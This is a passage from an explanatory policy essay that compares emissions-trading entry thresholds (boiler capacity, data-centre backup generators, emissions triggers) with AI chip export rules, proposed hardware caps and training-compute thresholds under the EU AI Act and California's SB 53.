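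The revised rule uses a chip's theoretical maximum speed, which it assumes is the highest figure in the manufacturer's manual or brochure. Running the chip slowly therefore does not lower a customer's counted capacity, just as running boilers below their maximum does not lower a factory's under the Court's default.

The H20 scored just below 2,400, the score at which the 2023 rule began to cover chips of its size. Its computing speed was about 15% of the H100's, a much deeper reduction than in the H800. But the H20 had fast memory, which is valuable for running finished models. In April 2025 the US government required an export licence for it because of its memory and link speeds, then agreed that summer to grant licences. Within three years, officials had dropped link speed as a criterion and then returned to it.

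### A limiter that its manufacturer undid

Nvidia's experience with a consumer graphics card shows why software limits need particular scrutiny. In early 2021, people were buying large numbers of gaming cards to earn the cryptocurrency Ethereum through mining. Nvidia designed its GeForce RTX 3060 to detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. The company said a secure check between the chip, its built-in firmware and the driver (the software a computer uses to operate the card) would prevent anyone from removing the limit.

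In March 2021, a few weeks after the card went on sale, Nvidia released a driver for developers that removed the limit in some configurations. The company said it had included internal development code by mistake and withdrew the driver, but people outside Nvidia already had copies. After Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, Nvidia deliberately removed the limit from its later cards through an ordinary driver update.

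The limiter would fail the Court's first condition. Removing it required no major technical work and no regulator's permission, and the accidental release showed that a manufacturer can unintentionally undo its own limit. A regulator's test on launch day could have confirmed that the card's mining speed was correctly reduced, but it would not have shown whether the speed would stay reduced, which is why the Court wanted permanence to be verifiable too.

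Even a secure limiter wouldn't have lowered the card's capacity in the sense used for boilers, because the card still ran at full speed on everything except mining. A comparable limit on AI chips would have to recognise prohibited training and leave other work alone. A regulator would need to be confident that the limit could make that distinction and that users couldn't bypass it.

Other hardware limits could still be useful despite this case. Nvidia was trying to influence who bought its graphics cards and had little to lose if the limit failed. A government that depended on a limit could demand much stronger protection and penalise a manufacturer that released the wrong software.

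### Proposals for hardware caps

Proposals for international AI agreements include controls that manufacturers could build into chips. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, of which five would limit the bandwidth or latency of connections between chips, four include kill switches, and three would use offline licensing, in which a chip needs a renewable digital licence to work normally. Only two would limit a chip's computing speed or numerical precision.

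A speed cap is the closest equivalent to a derated boiler. The manufacturer can make it hard to reverse by disabling part of the chip at the factory. In late 2023, Nvidia introduced the GeForce RTX 4090 D for China with 14,592 cores (processing units) instead of the standard version's 16,384. This lowered the score from about 5,285 to 4,708, below the main threshold of 4,800.

A regulator could test a random sample of such chips to confirm their speed, but might have to dismantle some of them to find out whether the missing performance could be restored. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes an auditing framework whose highest level of assurance includes destructive tests of hardware samples, but it doesn't consider that level feasible yet. A permanent speed cap also slows every legitimate use of the chip, which may explain why few of the proposals include one.

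Bandwidth caps would let chips communicate quickly within a small approved group, or pod, but slowly with chips outside it. One proposal would allow less than 1 gigabyte per second beyond the pod, compared with 900 gigabytes per second over an H100's fastest link. The caps are meant to keep small groups of chips useful while making it hard to combine thousands of chips for one training run.

If the manufacturer built each pod's membership into the hardware, the cap could last, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates chip-level versions as speculative because no chip enforces such a restriction today. Limits on a data centre's external networking are closer to practical. An inspector can see the cables and switches, but the owner can replace them, so this cap would depend on official permission and repeated visits.

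The effect of a bandwidth cap is also uncertain. Developers are finding ways to train models with less communication between chips, and startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, though these are far smaller than the leading models. Still, Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt that bandwidth limits will be useful in the long term, even though they include them in their own plan. Nobody has published a figure for the bandwidth that would prevent frontier training but permit other large scientific computing. After the experience with the H800, a regulator should want that figure before relying on a cap.

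Under a licensing scheme, a chip needs official permission to work normally. In one version, a chip whose licence expires falls to 1% of its normal performance, so 10,000 unlicensed chips would have the combined speed of 100 licensed ones. Intel has already sold a commercial product based on a similar idea, Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for a fee. It is much harder to stop a government from bypassing the licence when it has the chips in its possession.

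A licensed cap could meet the Court's definition of permanence even though the regulator can lift it at any time, because the owner can't lift it alone. But the chip runs at full speed while its licence is valid, so a capacity trigger should count the full figure until the licence expires and the 1% figure after that.

Some designs limit a chip's total computation instead of its speed. The chip would receive a usage allowance, subtract from it as it worked, and stop when the allowance ran out. This would cap throughput without reducing the chip's capacity while the allowance lasted. One design spreads 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each of which can stop an essential function. At about 40,000 transistors each, they would add 400 million to the 80 billion on a chip like the H100. That is only about 0.5% more, so space on the chip is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

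Verification is a bigger problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that inspectors should aim for tamper-evident chips, which reveal interference, because nobody can make a chip that resists every attack. That standard is reasonable, and works much like a seal on a boiler valve. Someone still has to look for evidence of tampering, and the authority must have a response ready if it finds any.

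An international scheme would also need governments to agree on who issues the licences. Hungary has one competent authority for a boiler in Hungary, but a country that buys chips may not accept another country's power to switch them off. Some designs would require approval from a majority of a group of governments, or from all of them. If approval had to be unanimous, any one government could withhold a licence from the others.

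All of these schemes would take time to introduce. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop the mechanisms, and that the new chips would then take another four years to become widespread. An engineer can modify an old boiler in place, but many of these caps would be available only in chips that manufacturers haven't yet made.

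Switching chips off is cruder but doesn't require a new chip. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a treaty proposal that would require operators to turn off hardware whose use inspectors couldn't verify, with continuous checks that it stayed off. Gathering chips into monitored facilities would make this easier, because an operator could cut the power to a whole site from one point. Apollo would have had a stronger case if its regulator had continuously checked that the third boiler stayed off.

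A limited electricity supply raises the same question as the slaughterhouse's cold rooms. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips but enough power for only 6,000. A regulator following the Court's reasoning about the most restrictive part of a plant might count 6,000 if expanding the supply would require major work. The power company could confirm the size of the connection. But chips are much easier to move than boilers, so the regulator would also have to make sure the other 4,000 stayed in the building.

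## How measured emissions correct the capacity test

A gas boiler rated at just over 20 MW is in the market however little it runs. The maximum of about 35,000 tonnes a year comes from running it at full power all the time:

20 MW × 8,760 hours × 3.6 gigajoules per MWh × 0.0561 tonnes per gigajoule ≈ 35,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide

The last figure in the multiplication is the standard emission factor for natural gas. Most boilers run much less than this:

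| How the boiler runs | Fuel burned in the year | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| Full power all year | 175,200 MWh | 35,400 tonnes |
| 10% load factor | 17,520 MWh | 3,540 tonnes |
| 300 hours at full power | 6,000 MWh | 1,210 tonnes |

The first boiler emits 29 times as much as the last, but the 20 MW threshold covers both. EU law lets governments correct for this by exempting some plants with low measured emissions.

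### Three exclusions for plants that emit little

Article 27 of the EU ETS Directive lets governments exclude installations that emitted less than 25,000 tonnes in each of the previous three years, provided they are subject to equivalent measures. If the installations burn fuel, their capacity must also be below 35 MW. Article 27a lets governments exclude installations emitting less than 2,500 tonnes, regardless of capacity, and backup units that ran for no more than 300 hours in each of the three years. Emissions from biomass don't count toward either tonnage limit.

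| Exclusion | Annual limit | Duty that remains | Hours a 20 MW gas boiler could run at full power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small installations | under 25,000 tonnes and, for combustion, under 35 MW | equivalent measures and monitoring | about 6,190 |
| Very small emitters | under 2,500 tonnes | simplified monitoring | about 620 |
| Backup units | 300 hours | simplified monitoring | 300 |

A 20 MW gas boiler emits 25,000 tonnes a year only at a load factor of 71%. A government that made full use of Article 27 could therefore exclude most gas boilers just above the 20 MW threshold from emissions trading.

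The operator of a plant released under Article 27 still has to reduce emissions in some other way. *Inclusion criteria for Phase III of EU ETS*, a briefing from about 2013 by the British trade association techUK, explains that when the United Kingdom belonged to the EU market, small emitters and hospitals had targets for cutting emissions instead of surrendering allowances. They paid lower fees but still needed a permit and had to monitor and report. The government guidance *UK Emissions Trading Scheme for hospital or small emitters* shows that these sites still have a separate type of permit under the UK's own carbon market, the UK ETS. Article 27a requires no equivalent measures, presumably because there is so little left to reduce.

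An installation needs three years of low emissions to leave the EU market, but only one year of high emissions to return. An installation excluded under Article 27 re-enters if it emits 25,000 tonnes or more in any calendar year, or if the equivalent measures lapse. For the smallest emitters, the limit is 2,500 tonnes. A returning plant can receive free allowances from the year it re-enters. It stays in for the rest of the five-year trading period, which prevents a plant near the limit from leaving and re-entering every year.

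The 50 MW backup boiler that runs for 400 hours a year and emits 4,000 tonnes qualifies for none of the exclusions. It is too large for Article 27, emits too much for the 2,500-tonne exclusion and runs 100 hours too long to count as a backup unit. The capacity limit in Article 27 is probably a precaution, since a 35 MW gas boiler could emit about 62,000 tonnes if it started running all year. But the government would see that increase in the next emissions report anyway.

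The exclusions also correct errors in only one direction. They can release a large plant that emits little, but they can't bring in the food factory's 15 MW boiler, which emits 26,000 tonnes. To include that boiler, a government would have to extend the market to smaller plants, as Sweden did for district heating.

### What governments lose by letting small plants go

Small installations are numerous but produce very little of the market's emissions. When the Commission first proposed an exclusion in 2008, with a stricter limit of 10,000 tonnes, it estimated that about 4,200 installations could qualify. These were more than a third of the installations then in the market and produced about 0.7% of its emissions.

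Governments have exempted far less than they could. According to *Small installations and hospitals exclusion*, a reference page that cites the Commission's reports on the carbon market, seven countries used Article 27 for 2019: Croatia, France, Iceland, Italy, Slovenia, Spain and the United Kingdom. The excluded emissions came to 3.81 million tonnes, or 0.25% of emissions from all stationary plants. Each excluded installation emitted under 25,000 tonnes, so there must have been more than 150 of them, and probably several times as many.

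A quarter of one percent is a small loss even if the equivalent measures achieve nothing. The case for excluding these plants depends mainly on how much their operators save, and techUK's briefing gives an example. A large data centre burned about 50,000 litres of fuel in a year testing its generators and emitted about 150 tonnes. Allowances cost 3 euros each at the time, so the operator owed about 450 euros, or £370. techUK estimated that fees and other external costs would approach £10,000.

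The paperwork therefore cost about 27 times as much as the carbon, though the comparison is a little unfair. The total seems to include fees that the operator paid only once per trading phase, such as £1,340 for a new permit. The operator also paid the regulator £2,550 a year and had to pay a verifier. Allowance prices were also unusually low. At 75 euros a tonne, the same 150 tonnes would cost 11,250 euros, about as much as the paperwork. Still, a site that emits so little doesn't have much to cut, and for the operator the fees are effectively a charge for owning generators.

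### Staying in the market after electrification

An operator that fell below 20 MW by switching to electric boilers could lose a lot of money. Suppose a dairy with two 12 MW gas boilers emits 20,000 tonnes a year and receives 14,000 free allowances, so it has to buy another 6,000. It then replaces one gas boiler with an electric one, and its emissions fall to 10,000 tonnes. If it still received 14,000 free allowances, it could sell 4,000 of them for 300,000 euros a year, assuming a price of 75 euros each.

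But the dairy now has only 12 MW of equipment that burns fuel, so before 2023 it would have dropped out of the market and lost the free allowances. The owner could have avoided this by leaving the old gas boiler connected but unlit, because idle boilers count toward the total. The rule therefore created a perverse incentive to keep fossil-fuel equipment just to collect the reward for no longer using it.

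The European Union removed this incentive in 2023 by changing Article 2 of the directive so that governments must offer such an operator the option to remain. A dairy that switched in 2027 could remove the old boiler immediately and stay until the end of 2035, when the next five-year period ends.

The operator chooses, so it will presumably stay only if its free allowances exceed its emissions. Governments then lose revenue, because they can't auction the allowances that go to the dairy. That loss seems reasonable for a limited period. The option covers only installations that entered through the 20 MW combustion test, so a glassworks that fell below 20 tonnes a day would not have it.

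### Backup generators at data centres

Data centres are a severe test of the capacity trigger because their backup diesel generators count in full but hardly ever run. Permit registers show that these generators have brought data centres into the EU market. Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency, which issues the permits there, lists about 120 installations in *Access to current permits*. About 30 appear from their names to be data centres, including ten Amazon sites and others run by Google, Microsoft and Equinix. The list also includes cement works, dairies and power stations.

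The EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Emissions Permit* for DUB 62, an Amazon data centre in Drogheda, covers 58 generators and two fire pumps with a total capacity of 374 MW. Amazon received its first permit for the site in January 2021, and the September 2025 version added 27 generators for a second building. Excluding the four units under 3 MW, the total that counts towards entry is about 370 MW, more than 18 times the threshold.

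Burning diesel emits about 0.0741 tonnes of carbon dioxide per gigajoule. If everything at DUB 62 ran at full power, the site would emit about 100 tonnes an hour, or roughly 870,000 tonnes in a year. An hour or two of testing a month, running one generator at a time at partial load, would produce a tiny fraction of that.

Amazon nevertheless has the same monitoring and reporting duties as a power station operator, and it must get the EPA's written agreement before making any change to the site's capacity or fuels that could affect the permit. The 2025 version also allows the site to burn hydrotreated vegetable oil, a diesel substitute. The fuel's emissions can count as zero, like those of other biomass, but the generators still count at their full rating in the capacity test.

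Irish data centres also receive no free allowances. A minister explained in an answer published by Ireland's parliament (Oireachtas, 2022) that electricity generation receives none and that data centres are classified as electricity generation. The EPA's *Ireland NIMS 2024*, the list of installations that Ireland sent to the Commission in September 2024, accordingly groups data centres with power stations.

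DUB 62 isn't unusually large. Another EPA document describes an Amazon site at Grange Castle, Dublin, and Business Post's *Meta seeks use of back up generators for data centres* gives the capacity of Meta's site at Clonee, which is also in the Irish carbon market register. The regional authority Regierungspräsidium Darmstadt (2025) approved a similar plant in Frankfurt, and the Environment Agency (2023) approved one in Slough, England.

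| Site | Generators | Combined capacity | Multiple of 20 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clonee, Ireland | 90 | 743 MW | 37 |
| Grange Castle, Ireland | 73 | 461 MW | 23 |
| Frankfurt, Germany | 60 | up to 392 MW | 20 |
| DUB 62, Ireland | 58 | 374 MW | 19 |
| Slough, England | 21 | 186 MW | 9 |

The Frankfurt and Slough approvals come from general pollution and planning controls, so they show the size of the equipment but not whether the sites are in a carbon market.

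The best evidence on reported emissions comes from Britain. In October 2024, techUK's *Technical and operational amendments to the UK ETS* used public UK ETS registry data to show that 27 data centre sites emitted just over 3,000 tonnes in total in 2023. That averages about 110 tonnes per site, which DUB 62 could emit in little more than an hour with everything running. Together, the sites emitted about a ninth as much as the food factory's boiler, which the 20 MW test excludes.

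techUK represents the companies that want to be exempt, but its main factual point is hard to dispute. Most of the generators have never run in a real power cut. The 27 sites also probably aren't a full count of British data centres above 20 MW, since many older ones had already left through the 2,500-tonne exclusion.

### How long the correction takes

That exclusion suits data centres well, but new sites have had to wait for it. The UK kept the EU's five-year cycle, under which an operator had to collect three years of verified emissions, then wait for an application window and for the next trading period to start. techUK calculated that a new data centre could spend ten years in the full scheme before leaving it.

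The British authorities have since shortened the wait. Under the government guidance *UK ETS*, a site that started in 2023 needed only one year of emissions below 2,500 tonnes to qualify for the 2026–2030 period, while a site running by the start of 2021 needed three. Sites that qualified must still monitor their emissions, and they lose their status if they exceed 2,500 tonnes in 2026, 2027 or 2028. The guidance does not provide for removing sites that exceed the limit in 2029 or 2030, so it is more lenient than the EU rule at the end of the period.

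techUK wanted the government to exempt data centres altogether, as it says Germany has done because their generators hardly ever run. It argued that other companies couldn't easily pose as data centres to exploit the exemption, since official registers already identify the real ones. techUK's *Government Response to the Consultation on Amendments* (2025) reports that the authorities accepted the shorter qualifying period but did not reconsider whether data centres belong in the market.

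The authorities were right to keep a test based on emissions, because a backup generator can become a regular source of power. Meta applied for permission to run its 90 generators at Clonee for up to 500 hours a year when Ireland's grid ran short. If their 743 MW capacity refers to fuel input, as the size of each generator suggests, 500 hours at full power would emit about 99,000 tonnes. The EPA's *Ireland’s greenhouse gas emissions from power generation and industry down* (2026) reports that Irish power stations and industry in the carbon market emitted 10.67 million tonnes in 2025. One data centre could have added almost 1% to that total, and a blanket exemption would have left those emissions out of the market. Under the capacity test, the site already has a permit and a monitoring plan if the generators start running.

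A limit in hours works poorly for a large site, as the same example shows. DUB 62 would pass 2,500 tonnes after 25 hours and could emit about 30,000 tonnes in 300 hours. Article 27a also applies the conditions for very small emitters to backup units, so the 2,500-tonne limit would presumably bring such a site back into the trading system.

The EU exclusions are optional, so a data centre benefits only if its government adopts them. Ireland still issues full permits to data centres. A country that used Article 27a could exclude an identical site after three years of low emissions.

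### Carbon markets that admit plants by their emissions

Some governments avoid the problem by using emissions as the trigger from the start. California's carbon market generally covers industrial facilities that emit at least 25,000 tonnes a year. China's national market sets its threshold at 26,000 tonnes, roughly the emissions from 10,000 tonnes of standard coal, and covers companies in power generation and, since 2025, steel, cement and aluminium. The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which collects emissions data but doesn't charge for emissions, also uses 25,000 tonnes for many types of facility.

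The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a carbon market for power stations in the north-eastern United States, uses capacity as the EU does, but it measures electricity coming out instead of fuel going in. Its standard threshold is 25 MW for each generating unit. The two boilers from the start of the comparison fare very differently under these rules:

| Scheme | Main entry test | 50 MW backup boiler, 4,000 tonnes | 15 MW factory boiler, 26,000 tonnes |
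|---|---|---|---|
| EU ETS | more than 20 MW of fuel input | covered | not covered |
| California | 25,000 tonnes | not covered | covered |
| China | 26,000 tonnes in a listed industry | not covered | not covered, because food isn't listed |
| US reporting programme | 25,000 tonnes, with a minimum capacity | not covered | must report |
| RGGI | 25 MW of electricity per unit | not covered | not covered |

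California's rule classifies both boilers correctly, but the state has to know what a facility emits before it can decide whether the market covers it. California therefore requires many facilities to report their emissions once they reach 10,000 tonnes. An operator at 18,000 tonnes has to measure its emissions but doesn't need allowances, and the state can see it approaching the higher threshold for entering the market. The EU has no similar early warning for a factory below 20 MW.

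Reporting from a lower emissions level costs money and doesn't remove the operator's uncertainty. A California facility that passes 25,000 tonnes for the first time owes allowances for all of that year's emissions, not just the tonnes above the threshold. At 30 dollars an allowance, going from 24,999 tonnes to 25,000 in a busy December could create a bill of 750,000 dollars before any free allowances. An EU operator faces a similar jump at 20 MW, but it usually crosses that threshold by installing equipment, which it can plan for.

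All three emissions triggers keep a plant covered for a while after its emissions fall. A California facility normally leaves only after its emissions stay below the threshold for a full compliance period, usually three years. China's 2020 rules require two consecutive years. An American facility can stop reporting after five years below 25,000 tonnes or three below 15,000. These rules make coverage more stable, as the three-year test does in Europe, but they also keep some small emitters covered for longer.

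The American reporting programme also has a capacity test, which spares many small facilities from calculating their emissions. A facility whose only relevant emissions come from ordinary fuel burning doesn't have to report if its equipment can take in less than 30 million British thermal units an hour, about 8.8 MW. Running all year, equipment of that size would emit about 14,000 tonnes on gas and, even on coal, only about 25,000. The operator of a smaller facility therefore only needs to check the rating plates. Only facilities above that size have to work out their actual emissions.

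The programme also leaves emergency generators out of its fuel-burning category, so a data centre with only backup diesel generators would not have to report them. This spares the operator the paperwork techUK complained about, but leaves the government without routine data to confirm how little the generators run.

In September 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed to end the programme's reporting requirement for most industries and to suspend it until 2034 for the oil and gas operations that would remain subject to it. If the proposal took effect, California could still apply its threshold because it has its own reporting law. A state without such a law would find it harder to start a market with an emissions trigger, because it would first have to find out how much each facility emits.

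RGGI regulators need no such search, because a generator's electrical capacity is on its nameplate and in public energy statistics. They also had emissions data from the start, since the federal acid rain programme already required monitoring at most units above 25 MW when RGGI began in 2009. A plant with 40% efficiency uses about 62 MW of fuel to generate 25 MW of electricity, so RGGI's threshold, measured by fuel input, is roughly three times as high as the EU's.

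RGGI's capacity threshold also applies to each unit separately. The main generators at DUB 62 would each produce less than 3 MW of electricity at that efficiency, so RGGI would not cover the site, however many of them Amazon installed. That is convenient if they stay idle, but it would also exempt a power station made up of many small engines that ran all day. New York has extended its version of the rule to some units of 15 MW and above. For the units that RGGI does cover, the bill depends on emissions, as in the EU.

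## Thresholds on the computation in a training run

Throughput triggers in AI laws are based on the number of operations a developer uses to train a model, much as the trigger in California's carbon market is based on a facility's tonnes of emissions. The main thresholds have been 10^26 operations in a since-revoked American executive order, 10^25 in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in California's SB 53. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is over the European threshold but under both American ones.

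### The thresholds in law

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, applied to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That was about five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, so no model known at the time exceeded it. The order also set a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, presumably because a much smaller model could be dangerous in that field.

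Developers above the threshold had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, who owned the finished model's parameters and how they were protected, and the results of tests designed to provoke harmful behaviour. Commerce sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024) that would have required quarterly reports covering the past three months and plans for the next six. A company that dropped out of scope would have had to file seven more quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed, so its obligations would have continued after it left scope, as they do in carbon markets. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule became final. The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals in Congress are not law, and the United States currently has no federal training threshold.

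The first of two steps under the EU's AI Act is for a developer to determine whether its model is general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This is only an indication. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is too narrow to qualify. Providers of general-purpose models have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

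The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, which adds heavier duties such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. Open-source developers also lose their exemptions from the lighter duties at this point, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The model must also be on the EU market, but this can include a model that a company uses internally, if the model is essential to a service the company sells to others or affects people's rights in the EU. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that an in-house model is out of scope.

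These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines for the first year. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or 15 million euros, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the separate duties for high-risk AI systems.

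California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers developers as soon as they start training a model on which they intend to use more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report when they release the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to resemble California's law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

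| Rule | Training threshold | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological models | report plans, security and test results to the government | revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents, keep the model secure | in force, with fines since August 2026 |
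| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; some duties also depend on revenue | publish safety information, report incidents | in force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations; some duties also depend on revenue | similar to California's, with faster incident reports | takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

### Calculating the figure from the model

A developer can estimate training computation from the model's design without knowing anything about the chips. For a standard language model, the Commission's guidelines give this approximation:

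C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To process a token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much computation, or about four more operations per parameter.

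Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a language model released in July 2024, makes a good example because the company published figures for both methods. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the EU threshold and well under half of California's.

D counts a token each time it is used in training. One model in the guidelines was trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times over, which counts as 10 trillion. P counts only the parameters used for each token, which in many recent models is a fraction of the total. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, its training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by this formula, which is below the EU threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly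 place the model far above the threshold.

### Calculating it from the hardware

The other method is the formula C = N × L × H × U, which multiplies the number of chips by the time, the peak speed of each chip and the utilisation. Meta reported 30.84 million hours of H100 time for Llama 3.1 405B and a utilisation of about 40%:

30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

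This is about 16% more than the first answer. Some of the difference probably comes from time the chips spent on restarts and other work outside the main calculation, and the simple formula also leaves out a few operations. Both answers put the model on the same side of every threshold.

The hardware method calculates throughput from capacity. Meta used up to 16,384 chips at once, with a combined peak speed of about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s. If all of them had worked throughout, the run would have lasted 78 days. Multiplying that capacity by 78 days and 40% utilisation gives the same 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

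The number of chips and the length of a run are enough to calculate an upper limit on its computation. At 100% utilisation, Meta's chips would have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations, slightly above the American thresholds of 10^26. To show that the run stayed under 10^26, one would also need the utilisation, which normally comes from the developer.

The reported total also depends on which peak speed the developer uses. The guidelines count operations equally at every numerical precision, but an H100 runs about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. A developer that trains at 8 bits would report about half the true total if it put the 16-bit peak speed in the formula but measured utilisation against the 8-bit speed.

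The Commission allows a 30% margin of error on the reported figure, so an estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP could describe a model whose training actually used 1.04 × 10^25. To be confident of staying below the threshold, a provider needs an estimate of no more than about 7.7 × 10^24. This margin is wide compared with that of a gas meter, but narrow compared with the differences between training runs, which can reach factors of a thousand.

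### What counts towards the total

The EU's 10^25 threshold applies to the cumulative computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, including work before and after the main training run. Developers usually begin with pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large, general body of data. They then fine-tune it for particular uses and often apply reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's parameters according to how well it performs tasks. The EU counts the computation used in all these stages. It also counts the computation used to generate synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model, unless that data is publicly accessible.

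Suppose a developer does the following work on one model:

| Work | FLOP | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.0 × 10^24 | yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | 0.9 × 10^24 | yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.3 × 10^24 | yes |
| Experiments that only taught the staff better methods | 3.0 × 10^24 | no |
| Safety tests on the finished model | 0.2 × 10^24 | no |
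| Counted total | 10.2 × 10^24 | |

The model is just over the threshold, although its pre-training run was 20% under it. The total for synthetic data has to include the computation used to generate rejected material. If the developer generated 100 answers and trained on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find those ten.

Leaving out the safety tests is sensible, since counting them would give developers a reason to test less. The treatment of public synthetic data is odder. If this developer had published its synthetic data, the counted total would fall to 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the model would be under the threshold with the same capabilities. The Commission leaves out public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from everything else on the internet.

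Distillation means training one model to imitate another. The new model's total also excludes the computation that went into the original, so a small model can gain abilities that took a lot of computation to create and still have a low count.

California's definition includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, but it doesn't mention synthetic data. The same model could therefore have a lower compute total under California's definition than under the EU's.

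The EU count changes when a different company does the later training. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If it cannot find out or estimate the original figure for a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. A third of the computation that went into Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify that model would not normally become a provider, even though a new model trained with the same amount would exceed the systemic-risk threshold.

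The one-third rule spares thousands of businesses that make small adjustments to other companies' models. But it gets more lenient as the original model gets larger, which seems backwards if larger models pose greater risks.

### When the developer has to give notice

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will cross. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate the total before pre-training begins, because they have to reserve chips and time in advance. A provider that plans to use 2 × 10^25 FLOP should therefore notify the Commission before the model exists. In the notice, the provider has to give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how it was calculated.

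The early estimate matters because large clusters cross the threshold quickly. At the average rate in the hardware calculation, Meta's chips would have passed 10^25 FLOP on the 18th day of a 78-day run. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at the same utilisation would take about three days. If the two-week notification period began only when a provider crossed the threshold, some providers could finish training before the notice was due.

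It's less clear when a plan is firm enough to report. A developer may plan a large run, lose access to chips and never start it. Erben and colleagues propose requiring notice when the developer commits resources to pre-training, and they want the rules to specify more fully how certain it must be that the model will cross the threshold. Commitment is a good point to choose because a signed contract or an internal allocation of chips has a date that officials can look up.

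A run can also cross the threshold unexpectedly. For example, a developer might plan for 9 × 10^24 FLOP, see that the model is still improving and train it for another three weeks. The guidelines tell providers below the threshold to keep monitoring their computation for this reason, including after release. A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold. It doesn't have to stop the run, but the systemic-risk duties apply as soon as the total passes 10^25 FLOP.

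The provider can argue in its notice that the model does not pose systemic risk. The duties continue while the Commission considers the argument, and end only if it accepts. Promising good safeguards isn't enough, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing the risk rather than as evidence that there is none. A provider that fails to notify the Commission risks a fine, and the Commission can classify the model without the provider's cooperation.

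California does not require a similar notice at the start of training. The public may learn about a model only when the developer releases it, although the largest companies must send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The proposed federal rule would have given officials the most warning, because companies would have reported their plans for the following six months.

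### How a run differs from a year's emissions

Carbon markets count emissions by calendar year, so a factory that emits 24,000 tonnes this year starts from zero in January and may never reach a 25,000-tonne threshold. A model's computation, by contrast, accumulates across years, because the EU guidelines treat any further development by the same provider after the large pre-training run as part of the same model. A model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP in 2025 would cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold if its provider added 2 × 10^24 in 2027.

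Counting computation cumulatively makes sense because later training builds on what the model already learned. It also prevents a provider from resetting the count by renaming an updated model. But the provider has to keep records for as long as it develops the model, and a small update can trigger a large set of duties.

Each model has its own total, however, so a developer could train twenty unrelated models with 5 × 10^24 FLOP each, using 10^26 FLOP in a year, and never cross the EU threshold. The carbon market would add twenty boilers on one site together. The difference makes sense because the capabilities of separate models don't add up the way tonnes of carbon dioxide do. If a developer merges the parameters of several models into a single model, the guidelines require it to add up the computation that went into each.

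The definition of a model therefore matters as much here as the boundary of an installation does for boilers. An official has to decide whether two training runs produced two models or two stages of one. The guidelines define a single model broadly, which is probably right, but they are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

### Why a count of training computation is a useful filter

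The count includes all the computation used to train a model, wherever the developer trains it. Renting chips from three cloud companies instead of one doesn't change the total, and neither does moving to a different data centre halfway through. The law also places the duties on the company that decides what to train and whether to release it. That company is usually better able to reduce the risks than the one that owns the data centre.

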